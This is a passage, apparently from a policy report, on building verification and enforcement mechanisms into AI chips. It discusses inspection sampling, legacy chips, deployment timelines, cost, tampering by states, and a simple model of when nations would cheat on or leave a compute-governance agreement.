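Sampling is therefore a good defence against a government that wants thousands of altered chips to train a large model in secret, but not against theft, since one compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system (Aarne and Petrie). To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 altered chips, inspectors would have to test about 3% of all production. The third column matters because some alterations are nearly invisible, as Dorschel and colleagues showed with swapped cells.

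### Old chips, time and cost

Governments would also have to deal with the AI chips that already exist. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' records, followed by random inspections to check that owners haven't assembled old chips into large unregistered clusters. A few companies hold most of the chips, which makes this easier, but a government could pressure those companies to falsify their records. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming chips, because anyone buying enough for a large cluster would be conspicuous.

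Old chips become less important as companies build new ones. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, chips made before the requirement took effect would provide half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. But more efficient training methods let people do more with the old chips. Aarne and Petrie reply that these methods also help those with the most computing power stay ahead, so governments could concentrate on the largest systems.

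Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add guarantee hardware to all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful for frontier development. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the process would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. They wanted deployment by 2027, in time to include the huge data centres planned for the rest of the decade, and only quicker methods could now come close to that date. One is to replace an existing server's network card with a guarantee processor. Firmware updates would be faster still, but they rely on whatever physical protection the chip already has.

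The cost might be manageable. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that companies would normally tolerate a cost increase of 1% or 2%, and 5% to satisfy a regulation, and that 20% might be acceptable with support at the highest level. Using processors from two blocs could raise a 5% overhead to 10%, a level that would probably require a treaty.

In 2026, individual parts have advanced more than complete systems. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that full governance built into chips isn't yet available for most hardware. It describes Keyfort, which adds secure clocks, protected updates and a reliable memory of earlier states to an open design for isolating programs. Rules that expire need all three, because an owner could otherwise escape them by turning back the clock or restoring an old state. Location checks are further along. Researchers have demonstrated them on Nvidia's H100 chips,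 and Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May.

### Tampering by states

A government that owns a data centre can attack its own chips for years without interruption. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out requirements for very high security, notes that commercial AI chips aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. It adds that new protections take years to develop and that buyers must press for them while designers are still planning a chip.

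Dalrymple is confident that mathematical proof can remove exploitable bugs from software, but is less certain about physical security. A chip's enclosure would need sensors for heat, force and electrical interference, and would produce noise to hide any leaked signals. Dalrymple argues this should be possible because anything entering or leaving a chip has to cross its surface. That is a reason to try, but it doesn't show that anyone can build an enclosure that would withstand attack by a determined state.

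Aarne and Petrie therefore add other checks to the enclosure. Inspectors would visit at random, cameras would watch the racks, and owners would have to explain any time when a chip was switched off. A government could still hide 2,000 chips in a secret laboratory and report that they had sunk with a cargo ship. If the chips needed regular licences, the other parties could refuse to renew the licences for those 2,000, which would do no harm if the report were true.

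### When a party leaves

The country that hosts the main factories could expel the inspectors and start making chips without guarantee processors. Existing chips would still be bound by the shared rules, so the country would gain uncontrolled computing power only as fast as it could make new chips. If it had a million controlled chips and made 50,000 uncontrolled ones a month, it would need 20 months to match its old stock. Other countries could respond in that time, for example by withholding equipment, since no country has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips. But they would also lose their main source of new chips.

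Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when it would pay to leave or cheat. Two rivals each value the agreement at 1. Breaking it starts a race, which ends in catastrophe with probability *d*. Otherwise, the party that broke the agreement wins with probability *q*. Winning is worth *W*, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Each side does better by staying if:

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *q* < 1

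If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, staying is better unless the first to cheat has at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, that threshold falls to 56%.

The model may overstate how stable agreements are, because it treats losing to a rival as equally bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this simplification. If losing were worth 0.3, the two figures would fall to 68% and 48%. In the second case, a side would benefit from cheating even if the other noticed at once and both then had equal chances.

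The advantage of cheating first also depends on what the hardware does. If it only checks compliance, a government that discovers cheating can immediately use its own chips without restrictions. If it enforces the rules, the cheat's rivals remain restricted until they bypass the controls or build new chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on checking would probably be more stable, unless breaking the rules for even a few hours could give one party a decisive advantage. Rivals who choose checking alone cannot use the chips to stop a dangerous training run.

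Enforced rules also cause a problem when a government leaves the agreement, because it keeps its signing key. If new rules need every approver's signature, that government can still block all changes for those who remain. To avoid this, the parties could agree in advance that the other approvers may remove any party that expels inspectors. But the approvers could also use that clause to remove a party they had falsely accused, so each party's veto would be only as secure as the procedure for judging accusations.
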